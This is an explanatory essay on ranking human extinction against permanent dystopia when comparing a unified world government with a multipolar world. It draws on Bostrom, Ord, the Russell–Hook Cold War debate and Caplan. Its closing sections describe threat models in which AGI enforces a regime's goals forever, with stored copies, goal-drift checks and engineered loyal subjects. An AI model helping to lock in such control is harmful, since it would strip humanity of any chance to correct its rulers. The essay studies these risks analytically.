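# Ranking human extinction against permanent dystopia and stagnation when comparing world orders

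## What is being compared: extinction, permanent bad regimes and world orders

A world order is the arrangement of political power over humanity. At present about two hundred states share that power, several of them have nuclear weapons, and no authority above them can make them disarm. These states might destroy humanity in a war that none of them wanted. A single authority over all of them could remove much of that danger by taking the weapons away and keeping them away, but it could also become a tyranny. Its subjects would then have no other country to flee to and no foreign power to rescue them, and with good enough means of control it might rule forever. Anyone choosing between the two arrangements must therefore compare human extinction with a bad regime that never ends. Moral philosophers disagree about which is worse because they disagree about what makes an outcome bad.

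### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the usual term for a unified world order, "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?*. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The alternative is a multipolar world, which has multiple independent powers and none above them, whether they are two superpowers or two hundred states.

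Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a world in which every advanced culture has come to hold the same basic values. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space lay within reach. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it could leave its inhabitants as free to pursue their own goals as a liberal democracy does.

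They are attractive because they can solve coordination problems. In an arms race, each state might prefer that nobody build the new weapon, yet each builds it because it cannot be sure that the others will hold back. An agency above them all could enforce the restraint that each would accept if the others did. Bostrom's list of problems that a multipolar world may be unable to solve begins with arms races that might end in extinction. It also includes a wasteful race to colonize space and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a terrible outcome.

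Bostrom's case against singletons starts from what happens to a bad state when other states exist. If it adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it. Some of them may invade or intervene. Part of the population emigrates. Technology and science developed elsewhere filter in, and better-run countries give reformers and revolutionaries an example to point to. A singleton has no other states to correct it in these ways. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself as a substitute, but a bad one could hardly be relied on to do so. He does not estimate how often each of these mechanisms has ended a bad regime. His argument gives a reason to think that a bad singleton would have wider reach and be harder to end than a bad state, but it does not address whether singletons would go bad more often than states do.

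### Lock-in

Conspiring officials or a successor milder than the founder can still undermine a regime that has no foreign enemies. Bostrom argues that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might one day be good enough to stop every internal challenge, and that a singleton could then be stable forever.

Lock-in is the point after which nobody can change a regime, a set of values or a distribution of power. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses the word in much this way, for events that make such arrangements "effectively permanent", such as the creation of a permanent world government. The physicist Jess Riedel, as reported in *What is lock in*, connects lock-in to Bostrom's term "singleton" by defining an AI singleton's values as locked in if they do not change over time. So a singleton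 is not the same as a lock-in. For example, a world republic that sometimes amends its constitution is a singleton, but much about it can still change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would make extremely long lock-ins technically feasible. AGI could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. This is not a forecast that anyone will use AGI this way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how AGI might also produce the singleton, if the first project to build it gained such a large lead that the project became a world government in practice.

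A regime can be locked in even if no one can tell. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a dictatorship that has taken over the world with the help of AI. A resistance movement forms and has good reason to expect victory within a lifetime, but no revolt can succeed, and only the dictatorship's inner core knows this. People might rationally go on hoping for the rest of history. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that a later discovery of the truth is only evidence of it.

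### Ord's classification

Extinction is also irreversible, and Toby Ord (2020) treats it in *The precipice* as one kind of lock-in. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he sorts such catastrophes by what gets locked in. In extinction, no humans remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, humans survive but civilization does not, as when a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced society never re-emerges. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. The term "permanent dystopia" covers this last case and regimes whose value is plainly negative.

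Ord further divides dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them, and an entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives examples of each. In an enforced dystopia, some inhabitants want the system and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one, though only local. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a toy example in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen hates the system but obeys it for fear of all the others. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants want the system and don't see what is wrong with it. The entry uses Bostrom's example of a technologically brilliant civilization of digital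 minds that turn out to have no conscious experience, so that nothing in it is good or bad for anyone.

Enforced dystopias are the kind of failure one would expect from a singleton gone wrong. Undesired dystopias are more typical of a multipolar world, because they persist through a failure to coordinate, which is that order's characteristic weakness. Humanity could also still go extinct under a singleton, through an accident or a natural disaster. Pairing singletons with permanent dystopia and multipolar worlds with extinction therefore matches each order with its typical worst failure, and both pairings have exceptions.

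What counts as a dystopia also depends on the moral theory. If everyone on Earth enjoyed, for ever, the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, most people would call that a triumph. According to the EA Forum entry, it might still be a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because worlds designed for the best possible experience would contain so much more happiness. A civilization that survives in comfort but never develops far beyond its present level is better described as a "permanent stagnation", a term that leaves open how bad the outcome is.

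### The neutral level, and why extinction scores zero

Comparing a world with people to a world without people requires a fixed point on the scale of wellbeing. That point is the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. By convention, it is set at zero. Positive numbers then represent good lives and negative numbers bad ones, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley puts it. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories for comparing outcomes with different populations, describes zero as the threshold at which life becomes worth living. The numbers apply to whole lives, so a person can have some dreadful years and still end above zero.

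Extinction usually scores zero from the moment it happens, because nobody is alive afterwards and there is no human wellbeing, good or bad, to count. One formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* gets the same result by assigning a wellbeing of 0 to every possible person who never exists. The zero leaves out the pain of dying, the years of life that the victims lose, and what happens to other animals. In her paper on existential catastrophe, Greaves separates the loss of the future from the horror of the event by imagining that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The value of humanity's future is then whatever would be lost in that case.

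Someone who sets the neutral level at zero can still deny that every life above it improves the world. Under what Greaves's survey calls critical-level theories, we subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. If the amount is 10, a billion lives at level 4 contribute minus 6 billion, although each is worth living for the person who lives it. A permanent drab regime could therefore score below extinction even if nobody in it was miserable.

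### Four rules for scoring

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it, which equals the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. A permanent regime ranks above extinction if the lives in it average above the neutral level, and below extinction if they average below it. Because the sum includes all future generations, a long future makes the total very large, whether positive or negative.

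Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The extra weight may be moderate or absolute. If it is absolute, no amount of happiness makes up for certain kinds of misery. No future can then be better than an empty world, and a future with trillions of wonderful lives and one wretched life per century is worse.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Greaves quotes in her survey, wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On these views, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive at the time, and the happy people who will never be born add nothing to the loss. Many who hold such views add an asymmetry, that it is bad to bring miserable people into existence, so the misery of a dystopia's later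 generations counts against it.

Pluralists hold that several things matter in themselves, such as wellbeing, freedom, knowledge, justice and the survival of humanity. They score an outcome on each and weigh the results, usually by judgement, since there is no agreed formula. Extinction ends all of these goods, whereas a bad regime may preserve some and destroy others. Greaves observes that almost all writers on population axiology set aside values other than wellbeing by assuming they are equal in the outcomes being compared. That assumption is plainly false when comparing a free world with a tyranny.

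### Worse, how much worse, and how likely

Suppose a good long future is worth 100, extinction 0, a dreary permanent regime 5 and a miserable one minus 100. We need only the order of these values to say which outcome is worse. The dreary regime is better than extinction, and the miserable regime is worse. To compare severity, meaning how bad a failure is if it happens, regardless of its likelihood, we also need the distances between the values. Measured from the good future, extinction loses 100 points, the dreary regime 95 and the miserable regime 200. The dreary regime is therefore nearly as severe a failure as extinction, even though it ranks above it, and the miserable regime is twice as severe as extinction.

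Likelihood is independent of both. To minimise expected loss, one multiplies each loss by its probability. If the only failure to fear from a singleton is the miserable regime, and the only failure to fear from a multipolar world is extinction, the singleton is the better choice only when its risk is less than half that of the multipolar world. If the singleton's failure would instead be the dreary regime, its risk could be slightly higher than the multipolar world's and it would still be the better choice. A person can therefore believe that permanent tyranny is far worse than extinction and still favour a world government, because they think extinction is much more probable.

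Published estimates are of limited help here. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, but that figure combines extinction, collapse and dystopia. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that a more sceptical method could give one in a thousand, because there is so little hard evidence about unprecedented events.

The label "existential catastrophe" also does not rank the outcomes that fall under it. Greaves examines definitions on which an event qualifies if it destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and she suggests that either 90 or 50 per cent would be a reasonable threshold. Extinction destroys exactly 100 per cent, because losses are measured against painless extinction. In the example above, the dreary regime destroys 95 per cent and the miserable one 200 per cent. All three outcomes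 therefore qualify under either threshold, although the miserable regime destroys more than twice as much value as the dreary one.

It also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that some people dispute this, including those who hold person-affecting views, those who give strong priority to preventing suffering, and those who think that humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives are worth. They would need a different benchmark, but she expects that they would still count some outcomes as existential catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology. The review of Ord's book suggests that avoiding a permanent dystopia is important on a wider range of ethical views than reducing existential risk as a whole.

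## Soviet world rule or nuclear extinction: the dispute of 1958 to 1962

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and many people believed that a war between them could kill everyone on Earth. Many in the West also believed that the Soviet Union would come to rule the world if the West gave up its bombs. Two slogans summed up the choice, "better dead than red" and "better red than dead", red being the colour of communism. Philosophers who argued over these slogans were ranking human extinction against a world tyranny, and their answers were directly relevant to whether Western countries should keep their weapons.

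### Russell, Hook and the two Khans

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, held in 1958 that Communist domination would be a lesser evil than the extinction of the human race, if those were the only alternatives. His main opponent was Sidney Hook, an American philosopher of the anti-communist left. They argued in the American political magazine *The New Leader*, which published Hook's "A Foreign Policy for Survival" that spring. According to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, the issue of July 7–14 carried Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's answer, "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

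In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell describes Hook as so appalled by the prospect of Russian world rule that he thought it better for humanity to cease to exist. Russell replied that we do not know the future, and that as long as humanity survives, the future may be immensely better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, where he considered the time of Genghis Khan horrible and that of Kublai Khan, only a generation later, admirable. He conceded that Hook could have cited plenty of examples pointing the other way, so history did not settle the matter. Russell then appealed to hope, which he thought any chance of a better world depended on. He admitted that this "was not a logical argument", but expected most people to find it convincing.

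Part of it is more logical than he allowed. Extinction rules out all later improvement, while a tyranny does so only if it never ends. Survival therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open when one may later be able to make better use of it. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) makes this point without appealing to hope. He argues that even if Communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it, and that the same would be true of an anti-Communist victory as Stalinists imagined it. His reason is that the dreadful tyrannies of the past were all reformed or swept away in time.

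The Mongol example gives this some support. Kublai was Genghis's grandson, so the change Russell admired came through succession within the ruling family, which could also happen in a state with no foreign enemies. But the Mongols never ruled the whole world and lacked modern surveillance. One dynasty's improvement is also weak evidence of how often tyrannies improve.

Russell had earlier recommended something close to the policy he was now attacking. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey 1984) quotes an October 1945 article in which he preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Over the next three years he repeatedly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war. In Lackey's utilitarian reconstruction, Russell reasoned that a short war while only one side had atomic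 bombs would be less terrible than a much larger war once both had them. Lackey also thinks Russell had the military facts wrong, since the United States had only two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948. But a war on that scale would not have ended the human race, so Russell could prefer war to world tyranny in 1945 and tyranny to extinction in 1958 without changing his mind about how bad extinction would be.

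### Hook's case for resisting

The *Autobiography* gives only Russell's account of what Hook believed, and Hook's own statements are more guarded. He restated his case in *The Cold War and the West*, a *Partisan Review* symposium (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962), and referred readers to the *New Leader* debates for his full reasons. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. If war came anyway, Hook (1962) thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that it would destroy all life and civilization.

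In this version, Hook defends accepting some risk of extinction to avoid a world tyranny, which doesn't require him to think extinction is better than tyranny. Suppose again that a good long future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a dreary permanent regime 5. If resistance leads either to extinction or to the good future, and surrender leads to the dreary regime, then resistance has the higher expected value as long as its risk of extinction is below 95 per cent. Someone who ranks extinction last can still side with Hook if they think the tyranny would be permanent and would destroy most of the future's value.

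Hook did argue that Soviet world rule would be hard to overthrow. People who resisted Hitler could look to countries that were still free, or at least hostile to him, and under Soviet world rule there would be none. A Communist dictatorship also organizes an underground of its own to destroy the real one. And a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to annihilate any community that refused to hand over its resistance fighters. Hook pointed out that the reasons that had persuaded people to disarm would then also be reasons for the fighters to give themselves up, since innocent people would die if they did not.

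Hook's argument resembles Bostrom's later one about bad singletons, but it relies only on a monopoly of the bomb, whereas Bostrom's relies on surveillance and mind control. Such a monopoly works much better against rebels than against officials who want reform, because the officials might come to control the bombs themselves. The historian Hughes (1962) noted in *The Cold War and the West* that authoritarian rule within the Soviet Union had become milder since Stalin died in 1953. This happened without a successful revolt.

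Hook also doubted that surrender would bring safety. He thought the Chinese Communists, once they had nuclear weapons, might be less peaceful towards Moscow than the West had been, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". If he was right, a Communist victory would have left two nuclear-armed Communist powers rather than a singleton, and humanity would have lost much of its freedom while still facing the danger that surrender was supposed to remove.

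Russell denied that a nuclear war could save freedom. In *Has Man a Future?* he writes that such a war might end the species, leave a few scattered bands of plunderers or, at best, lead to tight despotisms that ration every necessity of life. He grants that dying for a cause is noble if the death promotes it, but argues that a nuclear war could not produce ordered liberty. He also asked what right the opponents of Communism had to kill the inhabitants of India and Africa, who wished only to be left alone. Hook replied that if fear of a horrible death justifies capitulation, those who died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that the survivors found tolerable. His comparison shows that people may reasonably die to keep others free, but the Second World War left survivors who could be free, and a war that ended the species would not.

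### How the ranking affects the risk

Hook thought the Soviet leaders did not want war and would start one only if they expected an easy victory. He therefore believed that Western readiness to fight would keep the peace, and that announcing a preference for surrender over death would invite an ultimatum. Russell thought readiness to fight was itself the danger. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared the Cold War to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. Lackey credits him with introducing this comparison to the study of nuclear strategy, where game theorists later developed it.

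The structure of this game depends on whether one ranks extinction or tyranny as worse. The table ranks four outcomes for the West from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | If tyranny is better than extinction | If extinction is better than tyranny |
|---|---:|---:|
| The West holds firm and the Soviet Union gives way | 4 | 4 |
| Both give way | 3 | 3 |
| The West gives way and the Soviet Union holds firm | 2 | 1 |
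| Both hold firm and destroy each other | 1 | 2 |

With the ranking in the middle column, the game is Chicken, and the West should give way if it is sure that the other side will hold firm. With the ranking in the right-hand column, the West should hold firm whatever the other side does. The advantage of Hook's position is that a Soviet government that feared war above all else would give way if it knew that the West had this ranking. But if both governments ranked the other's victory below extinction, both would hold firm and destroy each other, although each would have preferred a compromise. This would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Lackey considers the only serious rival to Chicken as a simple model of the Cold War.

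Neither model includes the risk of accidental war. Russell reports that American radar had mistaken flights of wild birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had taken off before anyone discovered the error. He argued that such a disaster was unlikely in any given month but almost certain if the standoff continued for long enough. Hook's policy might deter a deliberate attack and still lead to an accidental war.

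### Jaspers and Arendt

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers devoted *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958) to the same choice. He feared that the bomb could destroy human life and that total domination could destroy everything that makes life worth living. He refused to put survival above freedom because he did not consider bare life the highest good. Human beings can risk their lives for something they value more, and he thought a life saved by giving up all freedom would no longer be fully human. He did not recommend war. He hoped that a moral change in individuals, and a politics built on it, would overcome both dangers.

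Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, was Jaspers's friend and former student. In the 1962 symposium, she objected that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the species for the same purposes (Arendt 1962). She traced "better dead than red" to the ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that anyone who loses their freedom loses their human nature. She wrote that hardly anybody believed this anymore, least of all the liberals who had revived the slogan. Her argument is also a problem for Jaspers. If people under a tyranny remain human, they can still love their children and learn things, and they may want to be free, so their lives may be bad but not worthless.

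Arendt did not sympathise with the opposite slogan either, which she thought amounted to signing one's own death sentence before anybody had passed it. She wanted to rule war out of politics, but she did not think world government was a safe way to do it. In "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?" (1957) she warned that a world without sovereign states would have its own dangers. Federated police forces would replace national armies and their old traditions and codes of honour. Under totalitarian governments the police had grown all-powerful while the army declined, so she had little confidence in how a world police would behave. Her worry applies even to a world authority that begins with good intentions, because the force that keeps the peace could also suppress dissent.

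### Those who rejected the choice

The editors of *Partisan Review* asked contributors about the slogan, and several refused to pick a side. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. replied, "I reject the notion that this is our choice", and argued that unilateral disarmament would be the quickest way to bring that choice about. The novelist Mary McCarthy called surrender to Communism a "scholastic issue", because she considered nuclear war a far greater danger at the time than a Communist takeover. Hook himself thought it absurd to call war and surrender the only alternatives, since the existing balance of terror was neither.

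The critic Irving Howe dismissed both slogans. He accepted that the extreme choice might one day have to be made, but saw no point in making it in advance while other courses of action remained. This is sensible advice to governments, but it overlooks Hook's concern that an adversary who wants to know how far it can push will try to find out in advance which way the choice would go.

The sociologist Dennis Wrong argued that, in practice, "better red than dead" meant accepting near-certain Communist domination in exchange for a few decades in which nuclear war would probably cease to be a threat, until the Communist powers fell out among themselves. Some risk of nuclear destruction would remain unless a world government held a monopoly on nuclear arms or humanity forgot how to make them. For Wrong, the real problem was how much risk of war to accept to reduce the risk of Communist expansion.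 Stating the problem this way removes the false choice, but one still has to compare how bad the two outcomes would be to decide how much of one risk to trade for the other.

*The Quick and the Dead*, an article in the magazine *Worldview*, treated extinction as obviously worse than Soviet rule. Replying to the writer Irving Kristol, it argued that having no world could never be preferable to having some world, and that a person may choose death only so that others can live. This makes extinction worse than any tyranny, even one in which everybody would rather never have been born. The total view, by contrast, ranks such a world below an empty one.

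### How long a tyranny would have to last

In *On Revolution*, Arendt (1963) accused both sides of bad faith. She wrote that people who said "better dead than red" privately expected civilization to survive the war, while people who said "better red than dead" privately expected that freedom would not vanish forever. If she was right, almost everyone in the dispute was comparing a war that might leave survivors with a tyranny that might end, rather than extinction with permanent tyranny.

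A long tyranny is very different from a permanent one. Suppose a world tyranny has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and on average it lasts a thousand years. That would be an unprecedented horror, but if humanity could survive for a million years, the tyranny would take up only a thousandth of that time.

| Chance of ending in each century | Chance of having ended within ten centuries | Average duration | Share of a million-year future |
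|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 65% | 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100,000 years | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | No end | 100% |

In the first three rows, most of the long future remains after the tyranny ends, so Russell's argument is strong. In the last row it has no force, because conditions never improve. Even if overthrow is possible in every century, the regime may last forever if the chance of overthrow keeps shrinking. Suppose the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each century as the regime gets better at surveillance. The regime then has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

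The argument also depends on how often new tyrannies arise after old ones end. If tyrannies end at a rate of 10 per cent a century, but free periods give way to new tyrannies at the same rate, humanity will spend about half of the long future under tyranny. Russell's Mongol example shows only a change for the better, and he conceded to Hook that there were instances of change for the worse.

All of these calculations give great weight to people who do not yet exist, as the total view does. Person-affecting views give much less weight to a liberation in the distant future. If a tyranny has a 10 per cent chance of ending each century, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of falling within fifty years, so most adults alive at the takeover would die under it. Many defenders of person-affecting views also accept an asymmetry, counting the misery of later generations but not the happiness that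 follows liberation, which makes survival look even worse. On a suffering-focused view that gives absolute priority to preventing suffering, survival has option value only if the survivors might prevent suffering. Reversibility matters a great deal to most pluralists, because they can value the recovery of freedom and knowledge as well as happiness. Jaspers might still reply that some ways of surviving are too degrading to accept, however long the future.

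Neither Russell nor Hook could show which row of the table described Soviet world rule. Russell's evidence was past tyrannies, none of which had ruled the world. Hook explained plausibly why revolts would fail, but he did not show that the regime could never change from within. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, which fits both Russell's belief that tyrannies end and Hook's hope, in 1962, that the people of the Communist world would eventually win their own freedom. But Hook's hope rested partly on a free society outside the Soviet bloc, which he expected to unsettle the regime and encourage its opponents. A Soviet world state would have had no free society outside it, so the 1991 collapse is weak evidence about how long such a state would have lasted.

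### What permanence means for the two world orders

The chance that a tyranny would be permanent largely determines how much tyranny risk is worth accepting to avoid extinction. On the earlier values, a miserable permanent regime scores minus 100. If a temporary tyranny lasts a thousand years out of a million and the good future then resumes, it loses only 0.2 points, compared with 100 for extinction and 200 for the permanent regime. These losses determine the break-even ratio, which is the highest ratio of tyranny risk under a singleton to extinction risk under a multipolar world at which the singleton is still the better choice.

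If 1 per cent of world tyrannies would be permanent, the ratio is about 45, so the singleton would be the better choice even if it were forty times as likely to become a tyranny as the multipolar world was to go extinct. The ratio falls to about 5 if 10 per cent would be permanent, about 1 if 50 per cent would be, and one half if all would be. A worse permanent regime, or a suffering-focused weighting, would lower all these ratios.

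The chance that a multipolar world destroys itself also grows with time. Russell's warning about false alarms and his hope that tyrannies end both depend on a small chance adding up over many years. A multipolar world with a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself each century has a 65 per cent chance of doing so within ten centuries. If both chances stay constant, the tyranny will almost certainly end eventually, and the multipolar world will almost certainly die out. That favours the singleton, but less than it seems to, because if a tyranny breaks up into rival states with nuclear weapons, humanity faces the risk of extinction again.

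Both chances probably depend on how the singleton is built. A world authority prevents nuclear war by holding all the nuclear weapons and allowing no rival to arm, and Hook expected these same powers to make resistance hopeless. If its constitution made it easier to remove, for instance by leaving some armed force outside its control, a tyranny would be less likely to last, but the authority would also be less able to stop a war.

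## A totalitarian world state that never ends

Hook explained why rebels could not defeat a world tyranny, but he said little about officials who lose faith in it. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian rule has usually ended because the leaders died and their successors no longer believed in the system. He argues that a world government with better technology could prevent this.

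Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Most people do not want to be changed this way, so such governments rely on terror. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. Authoritarian governments, which oppress people without trying to remake them, have lasted much longer, and many provide reasonable prosperity.

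### Why totalitarian rule has ended

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan concludes that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

The Soviet Union and China changed course after Stalin and Mao died. Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming and moved towards a market economy. Caplan thinks the new leaders changed course because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the old policies had become unsustainable. Both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the reformers' colleagues could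 have prevented the reforms by making loyalty to the system their top priority. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, could have considered only hardliners in 1985 instead of appointing Gorbachev, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

The leaders lost faith largely because freer countries existed. News from abroad got past the censors, and senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can shield its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world. Its economy and army fall behind until other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves.

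This account rests on very few cases. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation because its events were closely connected. North Korea's ruling family has since passed power to a third generation, which fits his view that isolation prolongs totalitarian regimes. But one more case does not show how long they could last.

### How a world state could last

A world state would have no richer neighbours, so its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could neglect science and the economy without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier for officials to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

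A multipolar world could also end in permanent dystopia if all its powers were totalitarian. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superpowers divide the Earth and wage perpetual war. None of them sets an attractive example for the others' officials, and each has to keep up only with two other stagnant societies. The main danger to this arrangement would be secession, because any new country might liberalize and make the rest look bad.

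Caplan expects surveillance technology to add little to a totalitarian regime's lifespan, because Stalin's successors kept a nation in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret doubters within the party ended totalitarian rule, and other technologies might deal with such people. Brain scans could expose them, drugs could make them docile, and genetic tests could keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens, or stop its leader from ageing so that it rarely needed a successor. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

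Some of these technologies might also make terror unnecessary. If drugs or genetic engineering made people want to obey, the regime could achieve its aims without extreme brutality. The methods that would make a regime most stable might therefore make it less painful to live under, so it is harder to say whether a permanent regime would be worse than extinction.

### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

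| Condition | Probability |
|---|---:|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening becomes available under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He offers these figures as guesses, to make disagreements clearer. They imply that he puts the chance of world government within the thousand years at no more than 20 per cent, since a quarter of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. The figures are for a regime that lasts a thousand years. Caplan does not estimate the chance of a permanent one, which would be well below 5 per cent if most such regimes eventually fell.

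The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent reflects Caplan's main warning, that countries uniting against a global threat may create a greater one. Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free countries remained outside it. He dismissed another route Bostrom had raised, in which one country uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest, because he thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly.

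Caplan grants that totalitarianism would probably not kill everyone. Even under the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate, three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. But he adds that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and quotes the speech in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that promises a world of ever-increasing pain. An empty world would be better than that one on almost any view that counts suffering. But Caplan doesn't argue that a real regime would come to resemble it, and his point about docile populations suggests that it need not. He also accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

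### Preserving a regime with AI

Most of Caplan's technologies work by controlling what people think or which people are born. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that a machine could hold the regime's goals instead. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The rulers write a constitution, which may be very complex, and build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They either give this AGI control of the government or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. They store copies of the AGI in many places so no single accident can destroy them all. The AGIs that do the daily work keep learning, so their goals might drift, and the rulers reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to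 ask what the American constitution means.

The original AGI would never have to die, so the regime would have no succession problem. MacAskill adds that a ruler might survive as a digital copy of his own mind. With this technology, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime could guard against loss of faith by designing its subjects, many of whom might be AIs, to endorse it. MacAskill thinks this is much more likely than a resentful population held down by force. Such a dictatorship would not have to be totalitarian, since it would not need to spy on people who were certain never to rebel.

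A regime could start with much less than this. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to make another twenty very likely, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period. Seventeen periods add up to more than a million years, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. If it instead had a 5 per cent chance of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be less than 1 per cent.

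MacAskill and Caplan disagree about how the regime might arise. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could speed up progress so much that one country or alliance's small lead would soon become decisive, while Caplan thought no one could keep such a lead long enough. If MacAskill is right, resisting peaceful unification would protect the world less than Caplan's figures suggest.

### Doubts about permanence

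A regime with a constant risk of falling has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk is no more than about one in 14,000 per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, similarly argues that humanity needs an extraordinarily low risk in each century to have even a tiny chance of surviving for a very long time. He doubts that people today can do much about risks in distant centuries, and the founders of a tyranny might have the same difficulty protecting their regime.

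The regime's own mistakes add to the risk. According to Caplan, totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters because subordinates are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, but if a world state overlooked a serious enough one, humanity could suffer totalitarian rule and then extinction. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost all such dangers. He may be right about floods and epidemics, but his prediction depends on rulers wanting accurate reports from AI more than Stalin wanted them from his officials.

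In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and lock-in* later argued in much more detail that lock-in is possible. Rulers would still have to agree on the goals, build the first AGI correctly, keep rivals from altering it in its early years and apply it to circumstances nobody had foreseen. The original AGI may change its conclusions if it learns enough to understand a world a million years later, but if it learns nothing, it may misread the cases the regime brings to it.

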